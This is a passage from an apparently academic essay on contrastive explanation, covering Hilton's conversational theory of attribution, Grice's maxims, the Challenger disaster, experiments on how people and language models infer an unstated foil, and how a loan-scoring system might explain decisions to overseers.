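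We can see the differences by applying the theories to an invented example in which Sam drives home drunk after a party.

| Theory | Foil | Question about Sam | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaspars, Hewstone and Fincham | The event not happening | Why did he drive home drunk rather than not? | He had been drinking and his car was there. |
| Hilton and Slugoski | The normal case | Why was he drunk rather than sober, as usual? | It was a colleague's leaving party. |
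| Jones and Davis | Another choice | Why did he drive rather than take a taxi? | He wanted his car the next morning. |
| Fincham and Jaspars | What he ought to have done | Why did he drive rather than obey the law? | He thought the police wouldn't catch him. |
| Schank and Abelson | The plan succeeding | Why did he fail to get home? | The police stopped him. |

This organises the theories but doesn't show that any of them is correct, and it doesn't remove every conflict between them. The experimenters asked everyone the same question about Ralph's stumble. Jaspars and his colleagues predicted that people would find no cause, while Hilton and Slugoski predicted that people would blame both dancers. On Hilton's view, the theories make different assumptions about which foil people use when nobody mentions one. Adding a foil to the question should then change the answers.

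### Making the focus explicit

Ann McGill tested this in 1989, using a supposed difference between how people explain their own behaviour and other people's. According to this idea, a student asked "Why did you choose chemistry?" will probably talk about chemistry, but will probably talk about their roommate if asked why the roommate chose it.

McGill suspected that students interpreted the question differently depending on whose choice they were explaining. They would compare chemistry with other subjects when explaining their own choice, but compare the roommate with other students when explaining a roommate's. McGill therefore made the focus explicit, with questions such as "Why did you in particular choose chemistry?" Hilton reports that this greatly reduced the difference between students' explanations of their own choices and their roommates'. McGill tested a similar account of why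 people credit success to themselves but blame failure on circumstances.

Later research casts doubt on how common the original difference is. *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* (Malle, Knobe and Nelson, 2007) describes an analysis of 173 studies that found an average effect between −0.015 and 0.095 standard deviations, which is close to zero. The expected difference appeared for negative events but reversed for positive ones. McGill may therefore have explained a tendency that people don't generally have. Even so, McGill's experiment showed that people gave different answers when the wording made the comparison clear, and that is the result that matters for Hilton's theory.

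Small changes in wording can have similar effects. Hilton describes an experiment by Moxey and Sanford in which people completed sentences about Members of Parliament (MPs). They completed "A few of the MPs went to the party because" with reasons for going, but "Few of the MPs went to the party because" with reasons for staying away, although "a few" and "few" both describe a small minority.

The effect extends to physical events. In *How contrast situations affect the assignment of causality in symmetric physical settings*, researchers added a comparison that highlighted one factor in an event but was formally irrelevant to it. This changed which factor people treated as the cause. The change was larger when people had to choose one factor than when they could rate the factors on a scale. Asking for a single cause may therefore make people's views look more one-sided than they are.

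### Explanations in real conversation

In most of this research, participants read a description of an event and explained why it happened. Edwards and Potter (1993), in *Language and Causation*, objected that language-based theories of attribution, including Hilton's, were wrong about ordinary talk. They criticised the theories' account of how language relates to psychology, their model of everyday conversation, and their limited treatment of what people do by describing events.

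For example, if Joan says that Ralph tripped over her feet, she makes the stumble sound like his fault. Ralph might say that they bumped into each other. An experimenter who supplies only Joan's description has partly decided who is at fault before anyone answers the question.

Hilton accepted that laboratory tasks might be unrepresentative, and with Mathes and Trabasso he studied real explanations in newspaper coverage of the Challenger space shuttle disaster. As the evidence came in, the *New York Times* gradually narrowed its explanation from the booster rockets to rubber seals that failed in the cold. But a newspaper's investigation of an accident is quite unlike an argument between two people who each want to avoid blame, so the study answers only part of the objection.

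Edwards and Potter did not rule out a psychological theory of how people explain events, but they wanted it to start from the idea that speaking is a social action. Their objection is compatible with the finding that different foils lead to different answers. They added that speakers may choose a description, and perhaps a foil, to serve their own interests.

### Reasons and other causes

Bertram Malle and his colleagues objected instead that attribution theory treats people's reasons like any other cause. They compare two sentences that look almost the same. In one, Anne studied all night because she wanted to do well, so the desire was her reason for choosing to study. In the other, Anne was nervous about her results because she wanted to do well. Here the same desire made her nervous, but she didn't choose to be nervous and may not even know why she was.

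On their account, a reason is something the person had in mind when deciding that made the action seem sensible to that person. They distinguish reasons from the background facts that led the person to have them. If Kim didn't vote because she thought no candidate was trustworthy, that was her reason. Laziness may help explain her decision, but she presumably didn't think, "I am lazy, so I shouldn't vote."

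Under Kelley's categories, both explanations would be about the person. Knobe and Malle argue that grouping them together isn't useful for studying how people explain their own and others' actions.

The objection affects Hilton's example of Sally more than his example of Ralph. Malle and his colleagues agree that people explain unintentional behaviour much as attribution theory describes, and Ralph presumably didn't mean to trip. Sally's purchase was intentional, and the natural explanation might be that she needed milk. But the experiment only let people choose something special about Sally, the shop or the occasion, or nothing special at all. They may therefore have chosen "nothing special" only because none of the options gave her reason.

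Hilton could reply that foils also help us choose between reasons. He asks why the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Japan in 1945. If the foil is defeating Japan by conventional means, he answers that American leaders wanted to avoid the enormous loss of life of an invasion. If the foil is dropping a bomb on North Korea in 1951, his answer is that in 1945 they did not fear nuclear retaliation by Japan's allies. Both answers refer to what the leaders wanted or believed, and the foil determines which one is useful.

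But we can't tell from the foil whether the questioner wants a reason in the first place, which is the difficulty van Fraassen's porch light example raised.

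## Truth and relevance: Hilton's two standards for an explanation

When the boy told his father that the porch light was on because the switch was closed, his answer was true. To explain what is wrong with such answers, Hilton drew on the philosopher Paul Grice, who had studied what people expect of each other in conversation.

### Grice's maxims

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, started from the idea that conversation is usually cooperative. The speakers share some purpose, if only for the moment, and each expects the other's remarks to serve it. Grice called this the cooperative principle and listed four kinds of maxim that follow from it:

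- Quantity: give as much information as the conversation requires, and no more.
- Quality: try to say what is true. Don't say what you believe to be false or have too little evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid obscure or ambiguous expressions.

People have similar expectations when they work together. Someone who needs four screws while mending a car expects a helper to hand over four, and someone who needs sugar for a cake doesn't expect salt.

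Grice gave quality special standing: long-winded speakers draw milder criticism than speakers who say what they believe to be false, and he thought the other maxims might apply only once a speaker has met this one. Relevance gave him the most trouble, and he found it "exceedingly difficult" to say what kinds of relevance there are and how they shift during a conversation. Hilton's theory partly answers this for why-questions by treating an explanation as relevant when it bears on the contrast the questioner has in mind.

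Listeners who assume a speaker is cooperating infer more than the speaker says. Grice called this implied meaning an implicature. If a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by mentions a garage round the corner, the driver infers that the garage may be open and have petrol to sell, since the remark would otherwise be irrelevant. The remark is still true if the garage has closed down, so a true answer can leave a listener with a false belief.

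Grice was unsure whether saying too much breaks a maxim or merely wastes time, but he saw that it might mislead listeners who assume that the extra information has a point. Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger later found such an effect when they told people how many hours a week a student called David studied and asked them to predict his grades. Adding irrelevant facts about David made the predictions less extreme. People predicted better grades than they otherwise would if he studied for three hours, and worse grades if he studied for 31. In a follow-up, telling people that someone had picked the facts at random weakened the effect, which suggests that they had treated the facts as relevant because someone had chosen to mention them. Giving every questioner the lender's whole calculation may therefore mislead them as well as waste their time.

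### What each maxim requires of an explanation

Hilton applied the maxims to the Challenger disaster. The space shuttle broke apart just over a minute after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Suppose someone who knows nothing about rockets asks why it happened and hears that the weather was cold.

To see why the cold is relevant, the listener needs to know that rubber rings sealed the joints of the booster rockets and that rubber becomes less flexible at low temperatures. The cold rings sealed a joint badly, and hot gas burned through it. Relevance therefore depends on the listener's background knowledge as well as on the question.

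The maxim of quality applies to the story behind an answer as well as to the answer itself. Investigators first suspected the cold because the blast at lift-off might have thrown ice against the orbiter, the part that carried the crew, and pierced its skin. They dropped that hypothesis and suspected the cold again only when attention moved to the seals. The answer "because the weather was cold" was true throughout, but someone who gave it with the ice in mind would have had the wrong explanation. Hilton says we would reject the answer if we thought the story behind it was false.

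An explainer can meet the maxim of quantity by mentioning what the listener doesn't already know. For example, someone who knows about the cold would learn more from hearing about the seals. The maxim of manner requires words that the listener understands. An explanation that calls the rubber seals "O-rings", as engineers do, won't help a listener who has never heard the term.

*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) turns the point about knowledge into a formal theory. It represents what the receiver knows and believes as an epistemic state, K, and argues that we can judge how good an explanation is only relative to K. On this view, the same explanation may clear up a puzzle for one person and add nothing for another. But whether an explanation is true, such as whether the seals failed, doesn't depend on what the listener knows.

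### Diagnosing first and tuning afterwards

With Mathes and Trabasso, Hilton divided explaining into two stages. They called the first hypothesis generation. Its aim is to find the causal story that is most probably true, and such a story has several ingredients:

- Background facts are what anyone needs to know to follow the story, such as that a shuttle consists of an orbiter, an external fuel tank and booster rockets.
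- Problematic facts and events are those that may have played a part in the disaster, such as the weak seals or a puff of smoke near one of them at lift-off.
- A process links the problematic facts to the disaster. Here the process was that hot gas burned through a badly sealed joint.

People begin with vague hypotheses that may leave out either the part or the process. "Weak seals" identifies a part without saying what happened to it, while "something burned through" describes a process without saying where it happened. People then add causal links and specify the parts more precisely. They check whether each story is consistent and how likely it is to be true, until one remains as the most probable. The story about the seals did well because it explained several observations at once, including the smoke, where the explosion began and why there was almost no warning, since that part of the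 rocket had no sensors.

In the second stage, explanation tuning, the explainer uses the story to answer a particular question. If someone asks what part the shuttle's design played, the answer is the faulty seals. If they ask what was wrong with the decision to launch, or why Challenger exploded on this launch rather than an earlier one, the answer is the cold weather. Both answers come from the same story, so they are equally likely to be true and differ only in how well they fit each question.

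Tuning an explanation to a question does not rule out the factors left unmentioned. An engineer who hears only about the weather still has good reason to redesign the seals, because they remain a necessary condition of the disaster. Investigators who have ruled out the fuel tank have no such reason to redesign it. The answer "because of the cold" mentions neither the seals nor the tank, but the explainer left out the seals because they were irrelevant to the question, and the tank because it did not cause the disaster.

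A listener who hears only the answer can't distinguish these two kinds of omission. Anna's postcode lowered her score by two points, but a reviewer who is told only that the lender refused her because of a missed payment can't tell whether the postcode had no effect on her score or had an effect but didn't distinguish her from the typical applicant.

### Precision and probability

A vague explanation is more likely to be true than a precise one. "Something went wrong with a booster rocket" covers many possible faults, and "a rubber seal failed in the cold" is only one of them. The invented figures below show how the probability of being right falls as an investigator becomes more precise on the same evidence.

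| Explanation | Probability |
|---|---|
| A booster failed | 0.90 |
| A joint in a booster failed | 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72 |
| A seal in a booster joint failed | 0.72 × 0.75 = 0.54 |
| A seal in a booster joint failed because of the cold | 0.54 × 0.50 = 0.27 |

Each row adds a claim to the row above, so it can't be more probable than that row. If people cared only about truth, they would stop at the first row or say something even vaguer. Yet the *New York Times* spent weeks making its explanation more precise. Hilton concludes that a good explanation needs more than a high probability of being true.

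The conclusion is reasonable, but the newspaper coverage is weaker evidence for it than Hilton suggests. The figures in the table are certain to fall only while the evidence stays fixed, and in the coverage the evidence changed along with the explanation. His timeline begins on 1 February with a drop in power in the right-hand booster, followed a day later by a flame burning through one of its joints, and on 19 February by the discovery that this booster had been colder than the other. By then the precise explanation may have been more probable than the vague one had been at the start.

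Grice gives a simpler example of the same conflict. Two people are planning a holiday in France, and one asks where a friend lives. The other replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." This is too vague to help with the route, so the listener infers that the speaker doesn't know the town. The speaker answers vaguely to avoid making a claim without evidence, as we would expect from Grice's special treatment of quality.

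Much of attribution theory avoided the problem by accepting vague answers. Hilton imagines Justin, who wants to know why Laura was cool towards him on a date. She has been cool on earlier dates, she is cool towards other people, and most women are keen on Justin. Kelley's method therefore points to something about Laura. That is very probably true, but Justin needs to know whether she is shy or tough to decide what to do. Psychologists who asked people to choose between "something about the person" and "something about the occasion" tested whether people find a true cause, and learned little about whether they find a useful one.

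The lender can avoid the conflict between truth and relevance because it can see its own formula. "One missed payment" is as certain as "something in your credit history", and more useful. When an explainer has to infer what happened inside a system, each added detail makes an error more likely.

### The factory worker and the watch

If truth and relevance are separate standards, one should be able to change without the other. Hilton tested this with two examples from the psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth.

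In the first, a factory worker with lung cancer sues his employer. The cancer rate in the factory is nine times the rate in comparable industries, which makes his work look like the cause. The company's lawyers then reveal that he smokes heavily and that lung cancer runs in his family.

In the second, a hammer comes down on a watch and the watch breaks. The obvious explanation is that the hammer hit it. We then learn that this happened during a routine test in a watch factory. Now a fault in the glass seems a better explanation, because other watches survive the same blow.

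Hilton ran three experiments on how the extra information changed people's views of the original explanations, the factory work and the hammer. The first measured how necessary people thought each cause was for the outcome, and the second how much they revised their belief in it. In the third, they rated the explanation on several qualities.

| Judgment of the original explanation | Factory work and cancer | Hammer and watch |
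|---|---|---|
| How necessary the cause was | fell | did not fall |
| Belief that it was the cause | fell | no significant change |
| Rated truth | fell | no change |
| Rated informativeness and relevance | fell | fell |
| Rated quality of the explanation | fell | fell |

People thought less of both explanations, but for different reasons. The smoking was a rival cause, so they became less sure that the factory was to blame. They still believed that the hammer broke the watch, but the hammer was now part of the normal background and the glass was the abnormal condition.

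The watch case shows that an explanation can lose relevance while people go on believing it. The factory case doesn't show the reverse, because relevance fell along with truth, perhaps because people see little point in mentioning a cause they doubt. Separating the two standards fully would require an explanation that people come to doubt but still regard as relevant. The invented story about Anna's new job might work, because it would answer her question very well if it were true.

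The watch result is also limited evidence, because Hilton reports the direction of each effect but not the number of participants or the size of the changes. A small experiment can easily miss a modest drop in belief, so finding "no significant change" doesn't establish that belief stayed the same. But the pattern fits his theory's prediction, and it is hard to see why learning about a routine test should make anyone doubt that the hammer broke the watch.

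Another experiment suggests that people confuse the two standards even when asked about only one. Leddo, Abelson and Gross asked how likely various statements were to be part of the explanation for John stopping at a restaurant. People rated "John was hungry and had money in his pocket" as more likely than "John had money in his pocket". As a judgment of probability, this is a mistake, because the second statement is true whenever the first is. Hilton attributes the higher rating to hunger making the answer more relevant.

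In a follow-up by Hilton and Knott, people rated hunger as more informative and relevant than money. They also rated the money as more informative and relevant once they knew that John was hungry, as expected if relevance depends on what the listener has already learned. Evaluators need to be careful about what they ask raters, because people who call an explanation "likely" or "good" may mean that it suits the question it answers. Hilton's ratings of quality fell in both of his examples, although belief fell in only one.

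### Do explainers adapt to their listeners?

Slugoski, Lalljee and colleagues (1993), in *Attribution in conversational context*, studied people who give explanations, whereas the evidence so far concerns people who judge them. Participants read a police report about George, who was charged with assault after a fight at school. The report contained facts about George and about the circumstances of the fight. Participants then had to explain the assault to another person, who supposedly already knew about George, about the circumstances or about neither.

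People tended to name a cause that the other person didn't know about. They said more about the circumstances to someone who already knew about George, and vice versa. A second experiment repeated this finding and showed that speakers change their explanation of the same event depending on what the listener already knows.

The second experiment also compared people by self-monitoring, which is how closely they watch the impression they make and adjust their behaviour to suit. High self-monitors were no more likely than low self-monitors to tailor their explanations to the listener, and if anything less likely, contrary to some earlier predictions. Adapting to the listener may therefore be an ordinary part of answering a question, and may not require any particular social skill or wish to please.

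Slugoski and colleagues' results fit Hilton's maxim of quantity more directly than his account of abnormality, although they regard the results as support for the idea that people explain events by abnormal conditions. Their interpretation stretches the meaning of "abnormal". A bent rail is abnormal because most journeys don't involve one, whatever the listener knows. In the experiments, the chosen cause stood out because the listener hadn't heard about it. That is a different property, since a listener may already know about the only unusual feature of an event.

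The listener's interests also mattered in a study of how people explain mass murders. Norenzayan and Schwarz (1999), in *Telling what they want to know*, gave college students a questionnaire about several cases, with a letterhead that identified the researcher as either a social scientist or a personality psychologist. Students gave relatively more explanations based on the murderer's situation when writing for the social scientist, and relatively more based on the murderer's character when writing for the personality psychologist. Situational explanations were more common overall.

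Without being told, the students apparently inferred from the letterhead what the researcher hoped to hear, and they treated it as part of the question. A social scientist who asks "Why did he do it?" might mean "What in his circumstances led him to do it?"

The students may have chosen among causes they already believed in, or they may have asserted something different. The result fits the first reading well. A mass murder has many causes, and a student can believe that a man was both violent by nature and desperate after losing his job, then mention whichever suits the reader. But their explanations alone can't rule out the second reading, because they don't show what each student privately believed. A direct test would measure belief separately, as Hilton did with the hammer. If the letterhead changed which causes students mentioned but not their belief in each cause, they were only selecting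 among causes they believed in.

In an intermediate case, a student writes four sentences about a man's circumstances and one about his character. The student hasn't said which mattered more, but a reader will probably draw a conclusion. If the student then adds that the circumstances were the main cause, that is a claim, and it may be false. The lender runs the same risk. It can truthfully tell the colleague who approved Ben that income made the difference between Ben and Anna, but it would be false to say that Anna's income counted against her more than anything else, because income was the only part of her score that added points.

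### When the question affects the diagnosis

Hilton's two stages suggest that an explainer should settle the diagnosis first and let the question decide only which part of it to report. This allows a partial check, because a single causal story must then make all of the tailored answers true. The three answers about Anna pass because the same formula yields each of them, while the answer that cites the new job fails. Answers can pass and still be wrong, however. Investigators who wrongly blamed ice for the Challenger disaster could have answered every question about it consistently.

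People can't always keep the stages apart. A question often starts the search for causes, and so affects which causes people find. An investigator who wants to know why managers approved the launch will read memos and interview the managers, while one who wants to know why the rocket burned will examine the wreckage. They may favour different explanations because they have gathered different evidence.

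Listeners can also treat the wording of a question as evidence. Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, argued that people who overhear a leading question use the rules of conversation to infer that the questioner had grounds for asking it. If a manager asks a reviewer why Anna's unstable employment counted against her, a colleague who overhears may conclude, before the reviewer answers, that her employment was unstable and that the lender took it into account. This inference is natural because, under the maxim of quality, speakers should not say what they lack evidence for, but in this case it is wrong.

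Giving or hearing an explanation can change what people believe. Tešić and Hahn point to consistent findings that an explanation for an event increases people's confidence in it. In the four experiments of *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, people judged explanations with fewer causes to be more probable, and needed disproportionately strong evidence before they would favour a more complex one. Those who committed to a simple but unlikely explanation could then overestimate how common its cause was. Simplicity therefore influenced what people thought was true in these experiments, even though it seems to belong to the second stage, where brevity helps the listener.

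The audience may have a similar effect. Schwarz (1993), in *Judgement in a social context*, points to research on how different audiences affect the way people take in and remember information about a person. A reviewer who prepares a case for a colleague interested only in income may later remember less about the missed payment, and so have less to draw on when explaining the case to someone else.

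Hilton also assumes that the listener accepts the diagnosis, which an auditor may not. Charles Antaki and Ivan Leudar found that much of what people say when explaining is an attempt to back up a claim. They give the example "The water is hot because the central heating is on." This explains the heat to someone who has felt the water, but for someone who doubts that the water is hot, it is an argument that the water must be hot. An auditor who doubts that the missed payment affected Anna's score needs evidence that it did, and choosing a more relevant cause won't provide that.

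Software could separate diagnosis from answering more reliably than people do, if it finishes the diagnosis before it receives the question. The lender's system can do this because it calculates every part of Anna's score before anyone asks about her. With a large neural network, there may be no complete causal account, and whoever investigates has to start with some comparison, so the question helps determine the diagnosis as well as the answer.

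## Identifying the contrast a questioner has in mind

A prison priest who hoped to reform the bank robber Willie Sutton asked him why he robbed banks. "Well," Sutton replied, "that's where the money is." *Relevance relations for the concept of reproducibility* retells this story, which the philosopher Alan Garfinkel used to show how two people can have different foils in mind. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks rather than living honestly, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than grocery stores.

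Sutton later denied saying it. Cocheo, in *The unexpurgated search for Willie Sutton*, quotes a memoir in which Sutton credits the line to a reporter and says he robbed banks because he loved doing it, which would have properly answered the priest's question.

Anyone who gets the joke has inferred the priest's foil, even though the priest never states it. The third premise of the argument for tailoring requires whoever explains an AI system's decision to infer an overseer's unstated foil in the same way.

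### Which foil people hear in a question

Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, tested how people work out an unstated foil. They wrote five everyday scenarios in three versions each and showed the resulting 15 short stories to 200 people in the United States. In one scenario Sally opens a window, and someone asks, "Why did Sally open the window?" The questioner could mean any of three things:

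- Why did Sally open it instead of Frank?
- Why did Sally open it instead of leaving it shut?
- Why did Sally open it instead of turning on the air conditioning?

The three versions varied who wanted cooler air, whether the window or the air conditioning worked better, and whether it was hotter indoors or outdoors.

One group of 51 people read the why-question and chose the foil they thought the questioner meant. Three other groups judged the alternatives in different ways without seeing the why-question. The table shows how closely each group's judgments matched the first group's choices.

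| Judgment | Question to participants | People | Correlation with foil choices | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior expectation | What could happen next? | 49 | .58 | 33% |
| Closeness | What is closest to what happened? | 48 | .62 | 37% |
| Hindsight expectation | What could have happened instead? | 52 | .82 | 67% |

Prior and hindsight expectations differ because people learn something from the event itself. In one version, only Frank wants cooler air, the air conditioning works better than the window, and it is hotter outdoors. Before anything happens, Frank seems likely to act. Once readers learn that Sally opened the window, they may infer that she was hot too, or wanted to do Frank a favour. The natural foil is then Sally turning on the air conditioning.

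The two kinds of expectation were hard to separate because they correlated at .86. But an analysis predicting people's individual choices also favoured hindsight. Compared with treating the three foils as equally likely, hindsight predicted choices much better, closeness somewhat better, and prior expectation worse.

Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because "What could have happened instead?" is nearly a paraphrase of "Rather than what?" A bigger limitation for the third premise is that the questioner was fictional, so participants had no real foil to identify. The experiment therefore shows that people interpret why-questions predictably, but not that they interpret them correctly. Besch and Gerstenberg also told participants to assume that the questioner knew as much about the scene as they did, which an explainer can rarely assume about an auditor.

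The participants chose from a fixed list of foils for everyday actions, and they read the questions rather than hearing them. In speech, stress on "Sally" or "window" would often have shown which foil the questioner meant. Besch and Gerstenberg also suspect that explainers may favour foils for which they have a good answer. Software could easily have this bias. If the lender's system stores only the typical applicant for comparison, it will treat every question as a request for a comparison with that applicant.

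### Language models and the same stories

Besch and Gerstenberg gave the stories to four language models and collected 50 answers from each model to each question. The models had to reply with a single letter.

| Model | Stories on which its most common foil matched people's | Variation in its foil choices explained by its own hindsight judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12 of 15 | 31% |
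| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 15 | 37% |
| Mistral-7B | 6 of 15 | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 of 15 | 3% |

Llama matched people's most common choice on many more stories than the five or so expected from picking at random, but this measure ignores how divided people were. On a measure that compares the whole spread of answers, where lower is better, two halves of the human group scored 0.86 against each other, and Llama scored 1.65 against people.

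The last column of the table shows how strongly a model's judgment that Sally could have turned on the air conditioning was associated with choosing that as the questioner's foil. The association was moderate for GPT-5.2 and Llama and almost absent for Qwen. Besch and Gerstenberg tried to predict individual answers from each of the three judgments, but none did better than treating the foils as equally likely, for any of the models. They conclude that the better models' choices resemble people's but don't rest on the same reasoning.

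That conclusion may be too strong, since a model limited to a one-letter reply has no room to reason about the questioner. Newer models have also replaced all four, so the scores are weak evidence of what the best current models can do. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people may need to state the foil when they ask a chatbot why. Stating it would be sensible even with a better model, because the wording of a question often fits several foils.

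### Working back from the question to the questioner

Context can indicate which contrast a questioner has in mind when the wording does not. In *Background shifts affect explanatory style*, Chin-Parker and Bradner (2010) asked people to explain a sequence of events and varied the background conditions. This changed how often people gave a mechanism and how often they gave a purpose, the same choice the son faced over the porch light. However, the new background also changed what people knew about the events, so it may have given them different answers to choose from as well as a different idea of the question.

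Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Explanation as Rational Communication*, turned the use of context into a formula. In their model, Bob asks Alice why something happened, and Alice treats the question as evidence about what Bob believes. Let m be a possible set of beliefs that Bob might hold, and e an event that he sees. Alice assumes that

P(Bob asks about e | m) = p_curious if e is very unlikely given m, and p_spurious otherwise

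Here p_curious is the chance that Bob asks about something surprising, and p_spurious is the much smaller chance that he asks about something he expected. Alice then uses Bayes' rule to work out which beliefs would best account for his behaviour:

P(m | Bob's behaviour) ∝ P(m) × P(Bob asks about e now | m) × P(Bob asked nothing earlier | m)

The first term is how likely the beliefs seemed beforehand. The last term lets Alice learn from the events Bob didn't ask about, because they probably didn't surprise him.

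Suppose a colleague asks why the lender refused Anna, and the software assigns equal probability to two mistakes the colleague might be making. The colleague may think that the formula ignores missed payments, and so expect Anna to have scored 6, or that it ignores postcodes, and so expect her to have scored 4. Either mistake would lead the colleague to expect an approval.

Earlier that day, the colleague saw the lender refuse Erik and asked nothing. Erik earns €40,000, has three open loans and one missed payment, and lives in an unflagged postcode, so he scored 12 − 6 − 4 = 2. Someone who thought missed payments didn't count would have expected him to score 6 and would probably have asked about him. Someone who thought postcodes didn't count would have expected the refusal. If p_curious is 0.8 and p_spurious is 0.02, the calculation is:

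| Colleague's mistake | Before | Silent about Erik | Asks about Anna | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments don't count | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 17% |
| Postcodes don't count | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.8 | 0.392 | 83% |

The software should therefore mention the postcode. In both rows, the foil is that the lender approves Anna. An explainer who knows the foil may still need to know why the questioner expected it.

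Once Alice has an idea of Bob's beliefs, she compares the statements she could make. The value of a statement u is

V(u) = the expected sum of γᵏ × P(event k steps from now | Bob's beliefs after hearing u)

The event Bob asked about has k = 0. A statement u has a high value, V(u), if it makes that event and the events that follow less surprising to him. Later events count for less because γ is at least 0 and less than 1. Alice also considers a penalty, c(u), which rises with the length of the statement and with how much of it Bob already knows. She chooses u with probability proportional to exp(β[V(u) − c(u)]), where a larger β makes her more likely to pick the best statement.

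Chandra and colleagues tested the model on 100 people. Participants saw Alice leading Bob through a small town to buy a snack, sometimes by an odd route because a street or shop was closed or because she needed cash. When Bob asked why they were going that way, participants chose which facts Alice should mention. The model's predictions fitted their choices well across 15 scenarios (r² = .88). Without the penalty for telling Bob what he already knew, r² fell to .51.

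Working out Bob's beliefs mattered much less. A simpler version, in which Alice always assumed that Bob expected nothing unusual, still reached .86. This supports using Hilton's normal case as the default foil, at least when most questioners have ordinary expectations. The two versions differed in particular scenarios. In one, Bob accepts a turn to the east without asking about it, then asks about a turn to the south. Participants preferred to tell him that Alice didn't need cash rather than that one of the shops was closed. The full model predicted this because Bob's earlier silence suggested that he already knew about the shop, but the simpler version rated the two facts equally.

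The model depends on surprise, but Chandra and colleagues point out that people also ask why about things that don't surprise them, such as a friend's preference for chocolate over vanilla. Auditors may do this routinely. If an auditor asks about every fiftieth refusal, the question is not evidence of what the auditor expected.

### What people ask AI systems

Research on users' questions gives some support to the first premise, that overseers' questions carry a contrast. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) collected 168 user questions about an AI system's plans and classified 89.9% of them as contrastive why-questions. Many of these named an action that the user had expected instead.

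The classification was generous, however, and counted "Why am I still expecting the AI to make a human logical decision?" as contrastive. Any why-question can pass such a test if "rather than not" counts as a contrast. The questions that named an expected action are better evidence, because those users clearly had a foil in mind.

People who design AI products gave a similar account in the interviews for *Questioning the AI* (2020), reporting that users mostly ask why after something surprising. One designer was dissatisfied with a tool that attributed its prediction of poor sales for a pair of trousers to their boot cut, because it didn't show whether a skinny cut would have sold better.

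Users also make comparisons without asking why. In *What Would You Ask the Machine Learning Model?* (2020), people talked to a chatbot that predicted passengers' chances of surviving the *Titanic*. They often asked what would happen if they were older or travelled first class. They seldom asked directly why two passengers had different predictions. More often, they followed one answer with "what about Jack". A system that looked only for why-questions would have missed the foil in the conversation.

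Other questions have no obvious foil. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) added 11 questions to an existing list of what people ask about AI, including what a button does and whether the system learns from the user's behaviour. An overseer who asks these needs a plain description of the system.

### Four sources of an overseer's foil

An overseer's foil can come from an expectation, a comparable case, a rule or a suspicion. An auditor examining Anna's refusal might ask a question based on each.

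| Source of the foil | Auditor's question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | Applicants with her income and loans usually succeed, so why did you refuse Anna? | She had missed a payment. |
| Comparable case | Why did you refuse Anna when you approved Ben? | She earns €10,000 less. |
| Rule | Your policy is to overlook one missed payment, so why did you refuse Anna? | The formula doesn't follow the policy. |
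| Suspicion | Did you refuse Anna because of where she lives? | In an unflagged postcode, she would have scored 4 and you would have approved her. |

The auditor who cites a policy already knows about the missed payment and wants to know why it counted. The answer concerns the formula, and perhaps the people who wrote it, rather than Anna. *Argumentation and explanation in the law* allows a contrastive explanation to change either the facts of a case or the rules that apply to it, so it covers such questions. Software that can only vary an applicant's details would not answer the auditor's question.

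Suspicions are the hardest to infer because an auditor may have good reason to hide them. Asking openly about postcodes would show the lender what the auditor is looking for. But if the auditor only asks, "Why did you refuse Anna?", a system that compares her with the typical applicant by default will report her missed payment and omit her postcode, because the typical applicant has the same one.

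### Guessing, asking and giving several answers

The simplest way to guess the foil is to use the same one every time. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) assumes the foil is that the event did not happen, so "Why did the vehicle take road A?" becomes a question about why it did not take another route. This default can be too broad or wrong. *Explaining the Road Not Taken* (2021) gives the example of asking why an AI system chose to hire a particular person. The questioner may mean "rather than not hiring them" or "rather than hiring someone else", and the default covers only the first reading. A system can also predict the foil, for instance by estimating what a person would have decided, as in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024).

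According to *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, AI agents that face morally difficult tasks cannot yet infer the contrast accurately from an open question such as "Why this decision?" The paper suggests using contrastive explanations when only two decisions are possible, when the contrast never changes, or when people have time to state it. But having only two possible decisions isn't enough to identify the contrast. The lender can only approve or refuse, yet the reviewer, the colleague and Anna needed three different answers.

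Whether to guess or ask depends on what a mistake would cost. If a guess is right with probability p, a wrong guess costs W and asking costs A, then guessing is cheaper on average when

(1 − p) × W < A

In the example with Erik, the software estimated an 83% probability that it had identified the colleague's mistake. If asking takes ten seconds of the colleague's time, guessing saves time on average only if a wrong guess would waste less than about a minute (10 ÷ 0.17 ≈ 59 seconds). A colleague who notices that an answer misses the point can ask again, which may take less than a minute, but one who doesn't notice may accuse the lender of treating applicants inconsistently, which would do far more harm than a short delay. Overseers check decisions that matter, so a system that explains decisions to them should usually ask which contrast they have in mind unless its guess is almost certain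 to be right.

If a system asks users which contrast they mean, an operator who must act within seconds may have no time to reply, and some people are puzzled without thinking of any alternative. A menu of foils would help these people but might steer them towards the comparisons the provider chose to list. *Questioning the AI* recommends letting users name the outcome they had in mind and then ask follow-up questions, which leaves more of the choice to them.

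A system can also answer several contrasts at once. For Anna, it could list the missed payment, the lower income and the extra loan, each with its foil. She could read three answers quickly, but not thirty. Participants in Chandra and colleagues' study also rarely chose to tell Bob things he already knew.

A system that gives only one answer can still state the foil it has guessed. "Compared with a typical applicant, Anna had a missed payment" does this, whereas "You were refused because of a missed payment" leaves the foil unstated. With the first wording, the colleague who was thinking of Ben would see at once that the system had answered a different question.

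An auditor with a private suspicion can't safely name the foil when a system asks for it, and can't rely on the system to guess it. But the auditor can request many comparisons at once, with applicants who differ from Anna in income, loans, missed payments or postcode, so the lender won't know which comparison matters to the auditor.

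## The contrasts built into attribution and counterfactual methods

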